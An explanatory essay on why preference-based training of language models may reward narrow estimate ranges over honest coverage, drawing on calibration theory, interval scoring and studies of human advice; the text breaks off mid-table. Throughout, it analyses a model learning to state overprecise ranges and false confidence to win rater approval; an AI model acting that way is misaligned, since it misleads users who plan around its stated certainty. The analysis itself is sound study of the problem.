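# Feedback timing and why human preference signals favor sharp estimates over honest coverage

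## Ranges, coverage and how models learn from ratings

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to estimate quantities that nobody knows yet, such as what a repair will cost, when a parcel will arrive or how many people will vote. An honest estimate is usually a range. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater can see immediately how narrow a range is but usually can't tell whether the true value will fall inside it. Training on ratings may therefore lead models to give ranges narrower than their knowledge supports.

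A user might ask how long it will take to renovate a flat, receive two answers, 11 to 12 weeks and 8 to 20 weeks, and have to choose the better one before the builders have started. The narrow range is easy to plan around, while the wide one is not much help to someone who must give notice on a lease. The user can't tell from the answers which is more honest. The narrow range could be justified, since a builder who has finished thirty identical flats could estimate 11 to 12 weeks and be right nearly every time.

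### Coverage, sharpness and calibration

An interval, or range, is a lower and an upper bound for an unknown quantity, often with a stated confidence such as 90%. Its sharpness is how narrow it is, whether or not it contains the true value. Coverage is the share of a set of intervals that contain the true value, which psychologists call the hit rate. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. A forecaster who attaches 90% confidence to every interval is well calibrated if about 90 in 100 contain the true value.

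The table below shows ten hypothetical answers from one assistant, each given as a 90% interval. All figures are in weeks, and a value equal to a bound counts as inside the interval.

| Job | Range given | Width | Actual duration | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 3–4 | 1 | 5 | no |
| Kitchen | 6–8 | 2 | 7 | yes |
| Loft conversion | 10–12 | 2 | 14 | no |
| Roof repair | 1–2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
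| Rewiring | 2–3 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Garage conversion | 5–7 | 2 | 9 | no |
| Extension | 14–17 | 3 | 16 | yes |
| New windows | 1–3 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Basement | 12–15 | 3 | 21 | no |
| Whole flat | 11–12 | 1 | 15 | no |

Anyone can fill in the width column on the day the assistant answers, and the average width is 1.8 weeks. The two columns to its right stay blank until the builders leave. Five of the ten ranges then turn out to contain the true duration, so coverage is 50% against a stated 90%. Coverage describes the whole set, because each row is either a hit or a miss. One miss proves little, since an honest forecaster should miss with one 90% interval in ten. Five misses are stronger evidence, because if delays on different jobs are independent, a forecaster whose true coverage is 90% would miss five or more times in only about one in 600 such sets.

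Coverage alone is a poor target, though, because a forecaster can reach it with useless ranges. Nine ranges of 0 to 500 weeks and one of a few minutes, chosen to miss, give exactly 90% coverage. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore proposes that forecasters aim for the sharpest forecasts they can give while staying calibrated. It defines calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only.

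One of their simulations shows how two forecasters can be equally honest and unequally useful. On each of 10,000 occasions the state of the atmosphere takes a random value, and the quantity to forecast scatters around that value with a standard deviation of 1. An expert who observes the current state can issue 90% intervals about 3.3 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution issues the same interval every time, and it has to be about 4.7 units wide. Both reach 90% coverage. The expert's intervals are narrower because the expert knows more, and that is the only respectable way to get narrower intervals. (The interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, rates both qualities in one number.)

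Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, define overprecision as excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs. For intervals, this means bounds too narrow for the stated confidence. They distinguish it from two other habits that researchers had also grouped under overconfidence. People overestimate when they think they did better than they did, like a student who believes five quiz answers were right when only three were. They overplace when they wrongly rank themselves above others. People can be overprecise even about doing badly. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five out of ten, and 20 of them scored above five, the group was overprecise.

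Psychologists usually measure overprecision by asking people for 90% intervals around facts such as the length of the Nile, then counting how many intervals contain the true answer. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports that people's 90% intervals contain it as little as 50% of the time, so the assistant in the table would not be unusual among people on this test.

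### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training trains a model toward answers that raters chose over others. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the practical reason for it, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

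Developers begin with a model that has already learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the rater mark how strong the preference is on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert (2025), in a book also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers still reduce these marks to which answer the rater preferred before training. A rater's slight preference for "11 to 12 weeks" over "8 to 20 weeks" then counts as much as the preference of a rater who finds the wider range worthless.

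The choices go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict what raters will choose and then scores new answers in their place. Engineers often build it from a language model by swapping the final layer for one that outputs a single number, the reward. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

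Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of being chosen, and a large gap makes the choice nearly certain. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to logistic regression on differences in reward. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose an estimate of 11 to 12 weeks over one of 8 to 20 weeks. The best-fitting gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

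Only the difference between the two rewards matters, because adding the same constant to both leaves every probability unchanged. No particular reward value therefore corresponds to "true" or "well calibrated". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measure.

A crude reward model that scores answers only by the width of their range in weeks shows how a preference for narrow ranges on one question could carry over to others. The two renovation answers differ in width by 11 weeks, so a reward gap of 0.85 means that each extra week lowers the reward by about 0.08. The model would apply the same deduction to a range for a kitchen or a railway tunnel, however much is known about either. Real reward models use far richer features, and the text representations that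 Liu and colleagues list have from 768 to 12,288 numbers per answer. These models can learn that a wide range suits some questions, but only if raters' choices reflect it.

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model. The model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model before this stage, because an unrestrained model can exploit errors in the reward model. Training maximizes the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the reference model's. A larger τ penalizes drift more heavily.

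The best possible distribution for this objective is the reference model's probability of each answer multiplied by exp(r/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives the two renovation answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained model gives 11 to 12 weeks 70% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With τ at 0.1, the odds in favor of that answer become about 4,800 to 1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows that a majority preference among raters can lead a model to give the preferred kind of answer almost every time.

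Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best distribution shows that the reward of an answer equals τ times the logarithm of its probability under the best distribution divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model to the raters' choices in a single step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the log-ratio as an implicit reward model. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same kind of choices, so the model still learns whatever raters favor.

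### Where the truth could enter

Rating is the earliest stage at which the truth could affect what a model learns. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset, about who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second, hedged answer and could have looked up who was president, whereas a rater can't check an estimate for a renovation that has not begun.

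Raters are not required to check answers, even when they could. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both answers in a pair may be wrong. Bista cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Ratings are still useful because raters can judge tone, clarity and relevance well on the spot, and developers turned to them because nobody could write a formula for those qualities.

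Developers can also reward correct answers without relying on the rater's knowledge. In mathematics, they can build preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. They can also drop the reward model and compute the reward by checking the answer against a known solution or running tests that a piece of code must pass. This second method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now used alongside preference training to develop many models.

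A developer could in principle treat ranges the same way, by storing the answer, waiting for the builders to finish, and computing a reward from the actual duration. The standard preference pipeline has no step for this. The rating enters the training data as the rater gave it, and nobody revises it when the renovation takes 15 weeks. Ratings from users inside a product, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, have the same limit if the user clicks right after reading.

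### Hedges, probabilities and ranges

A model can express doubt in its answer in several ways, which researchers together call verbalized uncertainty. Asked the renovation question, it might use a hedging word ("probably about 12 weeks"), state a probability ("about 12 weeks, and I am 60% sure"), or give a numeric range ("8 to 20 weeks"), perhaps with a confidence of 90%.

Hedging words are the hardest to score. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people in which the word "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. People also hedge to be polite, for instance toward a boss, so a model that hedges less after training may have changed its phrasing more than its estimate.

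A stated probability is easier to test. We can collect all the answers given with 45% confidence and check whether about 45 in 100 are right. This convenience has shaped the research. Of the 53 publications on verbalized uncertainty that Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, most work with numerical expressions, typically a score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 100 for the whole answer. Some of the literature also uses "range" to mean a band of probabilities, such as a 60% to 70% chance of rain, rather than a range of weeks.

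Much of the evidence about preference training and confidence therefore concerns hedges and stated probabilities, and it applies only partly to ranges. In research on people, Moore and Healy pointed out that when someone gives too high a probability of having answered a question correctly, overestimation of their own performance and overprecision are the same thing. Asking for a set of ranges instead measures only the precision of their beliefs. The probability that "about 12 weeks" is right also depends on how much slack the reader allows in "about", whereas a range states the slack explicitly, so a rater can see it and dislike it.

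Whether preference training makes ranges too narrow depends on three questions. The first is whether raters prefer an estimate of 11 to 12 weeks to one of 8 to 20 weeks when they have no better evidence for the narrower one. The second is whether training on that preference makes models give narrower ranges, or whether the ranges were already too narrow before any rater saw them. The third is whether showing raters the true durations, or computing rewards from them, brings coverage back up to the confidence that the model states.

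## Why width is rewarded now and coverage later

A forecaster who wants approval has a reason to give narrow ranges even when listeners care a lot about accuracy. Listeners can judge how informative an answer is, meaning how far it narrows the possibilities, as soon as they hear it. They can judge its accuracy only when feedback arrives, which is usually later. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggested that this difference in timing may push people toward highly informative estimates.

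They described delayed feedback as a further incentive to be precise, on top of ordinary conversational norms. A forecaster who has to estimate next year's inflation might consider 5%, 4–6% or 2–20%. The widest range is the most likely to be right, but listeners may not appreciate it, because they expect a speaker to be informative as well as truthful. A forecaster who wants to be helpful, or to keep a good reputation, will therefore trade some accuracy for precision. The delay strengthens this temptation because the forecaster gets credit for precision immediately and blame for error only later, if at all.

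Their experiments tested the conversational part of this account. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group picked ranges from finer or coarser scales, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and 55% of the ranges contained the truth. Another group was asked for 95% confidence intervals, but only 43% of their intervals contained the truth. These intervals were not significantly wider than the conversational ranges. The median person in that group would have had to make the intervals 17 times wider to reach 95%.

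These results would be expected if people treated a request for a 95% interval like a friend's casual question, but also if they were too sure of what they knew. None of the three studies varied when feedback arrived, so the timing argument remained a hypothesis.

### Scoring error against claimed precision

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) proposed a model of how listeners weigh accuracy against precision. It measures a forecaster's error relative to the precision claimed, using the normalized error |t − m|/g, where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, so the midpoints of the ranges 120–140 and 130–132 miss by similar amounts, 29 and 28. The normalized errors of the two ranges are about 1.5 and 14, because the second range is a tenth as wide.

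Widening a range lowers its normalized error but makes it less informative. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the full formula as

L = |t − m|/g + α ln(g)

where a lower L means a more attractive estimate and α sets the importance of informativeness. Yaniv and Foster's own estimate of α was 0.74. The logarithm means that doubling the width costs the same whether the range grows from 1 week to 2 or from 10 to 20.

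For the United Nations question, 140–150 scores about 3.1 and 50–300 about 4.2. Lower scores are better, so the formula ranks the narrow range first even though only the wide one contains the correct answer, 159. Most respondents in one of the 1995 experiments also preferred the narrow range, and the formula gives the same ranking for any α above about 0.42.

To minimize L on average, a forecaster would set the width to the expected absolute error divided by α. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, that width is about 1.08 standard deviations, and the range contains the truth only 41% of the time. Coverage would be the same on easy and hard questions, since the width grows in proportion to the expected error. Yaniv and Foster's data roughly fit this pattern. On the five finer scales in the conversational study, between 37% and 56% of ranges contained the truth, with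 no steady rise toward the coarser scales.

The 41% assumes a listener who already knows the true value when judging the estimate, so in this model coverage is poor even without delay, and delay makes it worse. If the listener gives the error term half its weight because the true value won't be known for months, the best width halves and coverage drops to about 21%.

### How little one outcome reveals

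Even a rater who waits for the truth learns little from a single case. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence but its ranges contain the true value only 65% of the time. A miss is 3.5 times as likely from this assistant as from a well-calibrated one (35% against 10%), which makes it modest evidence of a problem. A hit misleadingly favors the claimed 90% over the true 65%, by about 1.4 to 1. Because 65% of outcomes are hits, most users with one renovation would trust the assistant slightly more afterward.

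A longer record can expose the shortfall. Take a test that wrongly accuses a forecaster with true 90% coverage 5% of the time and catches an overprecise one 80% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, the number of outcomes it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.9 − p)]²

where p is the true coverage. This gives about 13 outcomes if true coverage is 65%, 33 if it is 75%, and 250 if it is 85%. (Misses come in whole numbers, and an exact calculation raises the 13 to 18.) The formula also assumes that the outcomes are unrelated. If a shortage of plasterers delays every job in a city, 13 late renovations are much weaker evidence than 13 independent ones.

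Few people renovate 13 flats, and even fewer record what the assistant told them. A developer with many users could collect 250 outcomes quickly, so its main obstacle is waiting for the results and matching them to the answers.

Commodity forecasts show how long such a record can take to build. The US Department of Agriculture publishes price forecasts as ranges. Isengildina and Mattos describe a 2003 analysis by Sanders and Manfredo of the department's one-quarter-ahead livestock price forecasts from 1982 to 2002. The ranges contained the actual price 48% of the time for broilers, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. The department attached no confidence level to these ranges, so even two decades of data could not show that they contained the price less often than it had claimed.

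### An illustration: paying for hits only when someone checks

A simple reward model shows how the two timings could combine to narrow a range. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any actual training run. Suppose an assistant's honest belief about a renovation is a normal distribution centered on 14 weeks with a standard deviation of about 3.65 weeks. Its honest 90% range is then 8 to 20 weeks. The assistant pays 0.0283 points for every week of width, because the rater sees the width immediately. It earns 1 point if the range contains the true duration, but only if somebody checks, which happens with probability v. Its expected reward is

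v × P(hit) − 0.0283 × width

Extending the range slightly at either end raises the chance of a hit in proportion to the probability density there. The extension is worthwhile as long as v times that density exceeds the width penalty of 0.0283. The best range therefore contains exactly those durations whose density is above 0.0283/v, and this threshold rises as checking becomes rarer. With this penalty, the best range is 8 to 20 weeks when v is 1.

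| Chance that someone checks (v) | Best range, in weeks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0–20.0 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 8.7–19.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 9.8–18.2 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 10.6–17.4 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 12.0–16.0 | 41% |
| below about 0.26 | 14 exactly | 0% |

The assistant's beliefs are the same in every row. Coverage falls slowly at first and then sharply, because the density of a normal distribution is almost flat near its center. Below about v = 0.26, no duration is probable enough to justify any width, so the best answer is a single point.

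Real raters are less gullible than the raters in this model. A rater who has dealt with builders will distrust an estimate of exactly 14 weeks before the outcome is known, and marking it down for implausible precision supplies some of the missing penalty for overly narrow estimates. The model applies best to questions where the rater has no idea how much uncertainty is reasonable.

Checking every outcome (v = 1) would not fully fix this reward either. An assistant that knew less, with a standard deviation twice as large, would do best with a range that covers only 75%. Beyond a standard deviation of about 14 weeks, its best answer would again be a single point, making it appear more precise than an assistant that knew more.

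Statisticians have known about this defect for decades. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, showed that loss functions combining an interval's size linearly with its coverage can make paradoxical intervals optimal. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, relay a likely explanation: the penalty for width can grow without limit, while the penalty for a miss is fixed. A very uncertain forecaster can therefore receive a smaller total penalty by accepting a certain miss than by giving a range wide enough to avoid one.

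People under pressure to be informative may behave somewhat similarly. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how coarse to make their answers and found that they often gave answers in which they had too little confidence. This happened particularly when they knew so little that no answer was both informative enough and safe enough. When allowed to, some respondents avoided this conflict by answering "don't know".

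Rewarding only coverage would instead favor ranges too wide to be useful. If a range is scored only on whether it contains the true value, widening it can never lower the score, so the best renovation estimate runs from zero weeks to infinity. Accounts of guessing based only on the probability of being right have the same flaw. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example that, on such an account, "Some country will win the world cup" is a great guess.

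Rewarding only hits works if someone else fixes the width. When every forecaster must give a range exactly four weeks wide, they can score higher only by placing it where the truth is most likely to fall. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that this hit-or-miss score is essentially the only one that gives forecasters the right incentive for ranges of fixed width. But an assistant that always gives four-week ranges can't tell users how uncertain it is.

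### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, keeps the charge for width and makes the penalty for a miss depend on its size. For a range from l to u with stated confidence 1 − α, and a true value y, the score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

The distance is zero when the range contains y, and lower scores are better. (This α is the allowed miss rate, unrelated to the α in Yaniv and Foster's formula.) At 90% confidence α is 0.1, so each week by which the range misses adds as much to the score as 20 weeks of width. If the renovation takes 15 weeks, a range of 11 to 12 weeks scores 1 + 20 × 3 = 61 and a range of 8 to 20 weeks scores 12.

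To see why this makes honesty the best policy, consider raising the lower bound by one day. The range becomes a day narrower, which saves one day for certain. If the true duration lies below the range, the miss also grows by a day, which costs 20. Raising the bound therefore pays as long as the probability of a duration below it is less than 1 in 20, and lowering it pays when that probability is greater. The expected score is lowest where the two balance. In symbols, the derivative of the expected score with respect to l is

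−1 + (2/α) × P(y < l)

and it equals zero when P(y < l) = α/2. The same reasoning for the upper bound gives P(y > u) = α/2. The best bounds are the forecaster's own 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that leave a 5% chance on either side, and together they cover 90%.

The argument does not require a normal distribution, and the score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. With the beliefs from the illustration, the assistant can expect to score about 15 with a range of 8 to 20 weeks and about 63 with a range of 11 to 12, where lower is better. A builder with half the uncertainty could honestly give a range half as wide and expect half the score. The reward with a fixed bonus lacked this property because its penalty for a miss did not grow with the size of the error.

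Brehmer and Gneiting give another reason to choose the interval score. Only this score, or a simple rescaling of it, encourages honest quantiles, treats misses above and below alike, and stays the same when every number shifts by the same amount. Several large forecasting competitions have used versions of it.

Brehmer and Gneiting also proved that, for broad classes of distributions, no score makes it best to report the shortest range that covers 90% of outcomes. When a distribution is skewed, that range differs from the one between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Renovation times are probably skewed, since jobs overrun by months more often than they finish months early. A developer can therefore reward honest quantiles but has no comparable way to reward the narrowest range that is still honest.

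The interval score also depends on seeing the outcome. If a developer penalized width on every answer but checked for misses only with probability v, the best-scoring range at a stated 90% would cover the outcome with probability 1 − 0.1/v. That is 80% when v is 0.5 and 60% when v is 0.25, and at v = 0.1 the range shrinks to a point. The developer can avoid this by applying both penalties only to the answers it checks, provided that the choice of which answers to check doesn't depend on the ranges or the outcomes.

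### When a narrow miss scores better

The interval score can itself favor a narrow range that misses over a wide one that hits. For the United Nations question, the range 140–150 misses the answer, 159, by 9. At 90% confidence, it scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190. The range 50–300 contains the answer, so it scores only its width, 250, which is worse because lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, the multiplier rises to 40, so the narrow range scores 370 and the wide range wins. The two ranges tie at 92.5% confidence.

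Preferring the narrow miss is therefore not in itself an error, because the wide range gives almost no information and the narrow one is off by only 6% of the true value. Yaniv and Foster's account of the question doesn't state a confidence level for either range, so we can't tell which multiplier a sensible respondent should have used.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that a guess can be good even if it is probably false. In their example, Latif, a student, is choosing between four law schools. Past students with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, even though it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is also natural, but "not Yale" is odd, although it has a 62% chance of being right.

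Their explanation is that people trade accuracy against informativeness, an idea they trace to William James. They measure informativeness by Q, the proportion of possible answers that a guess rules out. A true guess is worth J^Q, where J is at least 1 and expresses how much the guesser values informativeness, and a false guess is worth nothing. The expected value of a guess is

P(guess is true) × J^Q

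"Yale" rules out three of the four schools and has an expected value of 0.38 × J^0.75, while "Yale or Harvard" rules out two and has an expected value of 0.68 × J^0.5. "Yale" is the best guess when J exceeds 10.25. When J is below 1.67, the best guess is the safe one, which names all four schools.

The same formula can justify narrow ranges. Suppose the renovation could take anywhere up to 30 weeks, the assistant has the beliefs from the illustration, and J is just over 10. The best guess is then roughly 10 to 18 weeks, which has a 74% chance of being right. A larger J would make the range narrower. On this view, the assistant makes no mistake by giving a range with less than 90% coverage, because that range is the useful guess the user asked for.

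Still, the theory doesn't justify every narrow range. If a good guess includes one possibility, it also includes every more likely one, so "Harvard" alone is a poor guess about Latif. An assistant that considers 14 weeks most likely could justify a range of 13 to 15 weeks but not 11 to 12. Because a false guess is worth nothing, the theory supports choosing 140–150 in advance but not preferring it after learning that the answer was 159.

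The defense also weakens once the assistant attaches a number to its range. Most listeners will treat "about 12 weeks" as a guess and allow for some error. But "11 to 12 weeks, with 90% confidence" means that such ranges should be right about 90% of the time. A user who relies on it might end the lease on a temporary flat after week 12, expecting only a small risk of being homeless. Under the beliefs in the illustration, the chance that the work lasts longer than 12 weeks is about 71%, so the stated 90% is false however much the user values informativeness.

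Yaniv and Foster suggested reading intuitive ranges as predictions of how large the error will be. In their data, wider ranges went with larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82, so people's ranges were informative even when they contained the true value far less often than they should have. A user who knew that an assistant's ranges were always five times too narrow could correct for it. But to learn the correction factor, the user needs a record of outcomes, and a user with one renovation doesn't have one.

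An assistant can also give a narrow range and state a lower confidence. In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) discuss a speaker who has to say how many people attended a party, and who is certain that there were between 40 and 100 guests and 80% sure that there were between 60 and 80. The wide range is safe but doesn't show which numbers are likely, and giving the narrow one without comment risks misleading the listener. The speaker could say "between 60 and 80" and add the 80%, but Égré and colleagues consider this complicated to say and think "around 70" is often better.

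That objection is weaker for a language model, which can easily add a percentage. Given the beliefs in the illustration, an assistant could say "12 to 16 weeks, with about 40% confidence". That range is narrow enough to plan around and the stated confidence is honest, but a rater would see the 40% immediately, just as they would see a wide range, and might like it even less.

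## Do people prefer narrow ranges?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. In some, people choose a precise estimate even after learning it was wrong, while in others they trust an advisor more for adding a range. The tasks also differed, and included ranking estimates, buying advice and deciding whose forecast to use.

### Choosing a range that misses

In 1995 Yaniv and Foster ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In one, which used the United Nations question, participants saw the ranges 140–150 and 50–300, learned that the correct answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. Yaniv and Foster report that 90% chose 140–150, although only 50–300 contained the answer.

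Delay can't explain this result, because the participants already knew the answer when they chose. They could judge accuracy and informativeness together, and most still chose a much narrower range that missed the true value by 9 countries. A preference for informative answers is therefore a separate cause of narrow ranges, and showing raters the true value might not remove that preference.

The question made the choice fairly easy, though. The majority's choice also gets the better interval score at 90% confidence, and the upper bound of 50–300 is six times the lower one. The wide range in the renovation example, 8 to 20 weeks, has a ratio of only 2.5, so a rater who rejects 50–300 might still accept it.

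*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes another study, in which participants judged the people who gave the estimates. They imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates and later compares the answers with the truth. For US federal spending on education in 1987, one aide answered $20–40 billion and the other $18–20 billion, and the actual figure was $22.5 billion. Participants then said which aide they would rather consult in future. A score that weighed error against the width of the range predicted their preferences. With the weight that Yaniv and Foster later estimated, such a score favors the aide who answered $18–20 billion, even though that range missed the actual figure.

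Listeners who know the truth may also judge an error more harshly when the speaker was more precise. In an example from the same paper, John promises to be at a meeting at 5:00, Bill promises to come at "fivish", and both arrive at 5:15. John's lateness seems worse because he claimed more precision, but people can judge him for it only after he arrives.

### The ranges people give

People who give estimates seem to anticipate this preference for narrow ranges. In the 1997 experiments, the truth fell within 55% of conversational ranges and 43% of intervals meant to reach 95% coverage. A third group of 44 participants wrote down a best guess and a plus-or-minus error for each of the 42 questions, and 45% of the resulting ranges contained the truth. The conversational ranges did better mainly because participants could choose a scale with a single interval covering every possible answer. Without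 those intervals, their coverage falls to 46%. Three quite different requests therefore produced almost the same coverage, and asking explicitly for 95% did not raise it.

Even the best participant in the 95% group needed intervals 5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Yaniv and Foster give the example of an estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States. Widening it fivefold around its midpoint gives 80–380 million. Widening it by 17, the factor the median participant needed, puts the lower bound below zero. Students who see this demonstration in class often call the widened intervals worthless.

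Expertise does not reliably improve coverage either. Yaniv and Foster cite a 1992 study by Russo and Schoemaker, in which business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries. Between 38% and 58% of the intervals contained the truth, about the same as for lay people. The managers may still have known more, since an expert who makes smaller errors but also gives narrower ranges can have the same coverage as a novice.

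Poor coverage can come from overconfidence or from a reluctance to sound useless. Ackerman and Goldsmith found evidence of both in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*. They gave 24 psychology students 20 moderately hard questions and 20 very hard ones, and told them to answer as helpfully as possible, as if a friend had asked. Students could give an exact number or a range of any width, and then rated the chance that their answer contained the truth.

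A student who wanted to be 70% sure of every answer could have given wider ranges on the very hard questions. Instead, average confidence fell from 71% on the moderate questions to 60% on the very hard ones, while actual coverage fell from 63% to 37%. The students knowingly gave riskier answers when they knew little, but they were aware of only 11 points of the 26-point drop in coverage.

Ackerman and Goldsmith also estimated the lowest confidence that each student normally accepted, which averaged about 70%. On the very hard questions, 45% of answers fell below the student's own minimum, compared with 27% on the moderate ones. A second estimate of the minimum gave 56% and 35%. The students might have felt free to give narrow ranges because they could attach a low confidence rating as a warning. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with 24 other students who gave no ratings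 with the answers they chose freely, and the widths and coverage hardly changed.

Rewards can also change how much detail people choose. In an earlier experiment that Ackerman and Goldsmith describe, participants chose between a precise and a coarse version of each answer, and correct precise answers earned more. When the researchers raised the relative payoff for precision, participants gave more precise answers and accepted lower confidence in them.

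Some people choose a specific answer even when it lowers their expected payoff. In experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter, which Yaniv and Foster summarize, participants read a description of a person and predicted which category that person belonged to. They often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broad one that included it, such as the natural sciences. The broad answer was always at least as likely to be right, and in one study it also had the higher expected payoff.

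### Advisors who compete for clients

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) studied what happens when advisors have to sell their estimates. According to a New Scientist report on Moore's experiment, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each advisor was but not which weights the advisor had chosen.

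More confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and the advisors' answers became more precise as the game went on. Buyers saw only how confident each advisor was, so the content of the estimates could not have influenced them. When each buyer could only accept or refuse the advice of a single advisor, the answers no longer became more precise over time. Radzevick and Moore found that advisors were overconfident even without competitors, and that overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident.

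The buyers' rule made some sense because people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know well, so a precise advisor is often the better informed one. The rule stops working when advisors learn that sounding confident attracts buyers whether or not they have the knowledge to support it. Preference training could reproduce this problem because it also rewards answers for being preferred over others.

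People show a similar preference when advisors state probabilities. Wake Forest University (2001) describes experiments in which college students compared two financial advisors. One expressed more confidence that a given stock would rise, while the other gave more cautious probabilities. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor. Stone, one of the researchers, suggested that many people take extreme confidence as a sign of competence or knowledge.

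### Experiments in which uncertainty did no harm

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) challenged the idea that advisors have to sound certain. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and either rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They varied the advisor's manner separately from the uncertainty in the advice.

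Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes advisors who said "I am not sure" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, and others who simply predicted it. The researchers made the advice itself uncertain by giving the Cubs a 57% chance, calling them "more likely" to win, or giving a range, such as 197 to 217 points for the combined score of two basketball teams. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how competent and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

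Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were unsure. But they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, whether it gave ranges or probabilities. The exception was the word "probably", which lowered ratings of advisors who otherwise seemed confident. When participants had to choose between two advisors, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. This is important evidence against a general preference for false precision, because raters in preference training also choose directly between two answers.

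However, participants who accepted the basketball range of 197 to 217 may have accepted one that was too narrow. The same researchers later calculated from past games that a forecast of one team's score lands within 12 points of the actual score about 75% of the time. If the two teams' scores are independent, a 20-point range for their total would contain the result in only about half of games. An honest 90% interval would have to be more than twice as wide.

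*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) then measured whether people act on advice that includes a range. Its 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who could earn small bonuses for accuracy. Participants made their own forecast and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human advisor. Some also saw a confidence interval around that guess. For instance, a football model might predict 45 total points and give a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

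In most of the studies, participants then submitted either their own forecast or the advisor's best guess. The table shows how often they chose the advisor's. Two studies instead measured how far participants moved toward the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it fully).

| Study and task | Stated confidence | Best guess only | With interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basketball points | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | no |
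| 2. Basketball points | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | yes |
| 3. Basketball, one choice for all games | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | yes |
| 4. Baseball hits | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | no |
| 5. Baseball hits | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | no |
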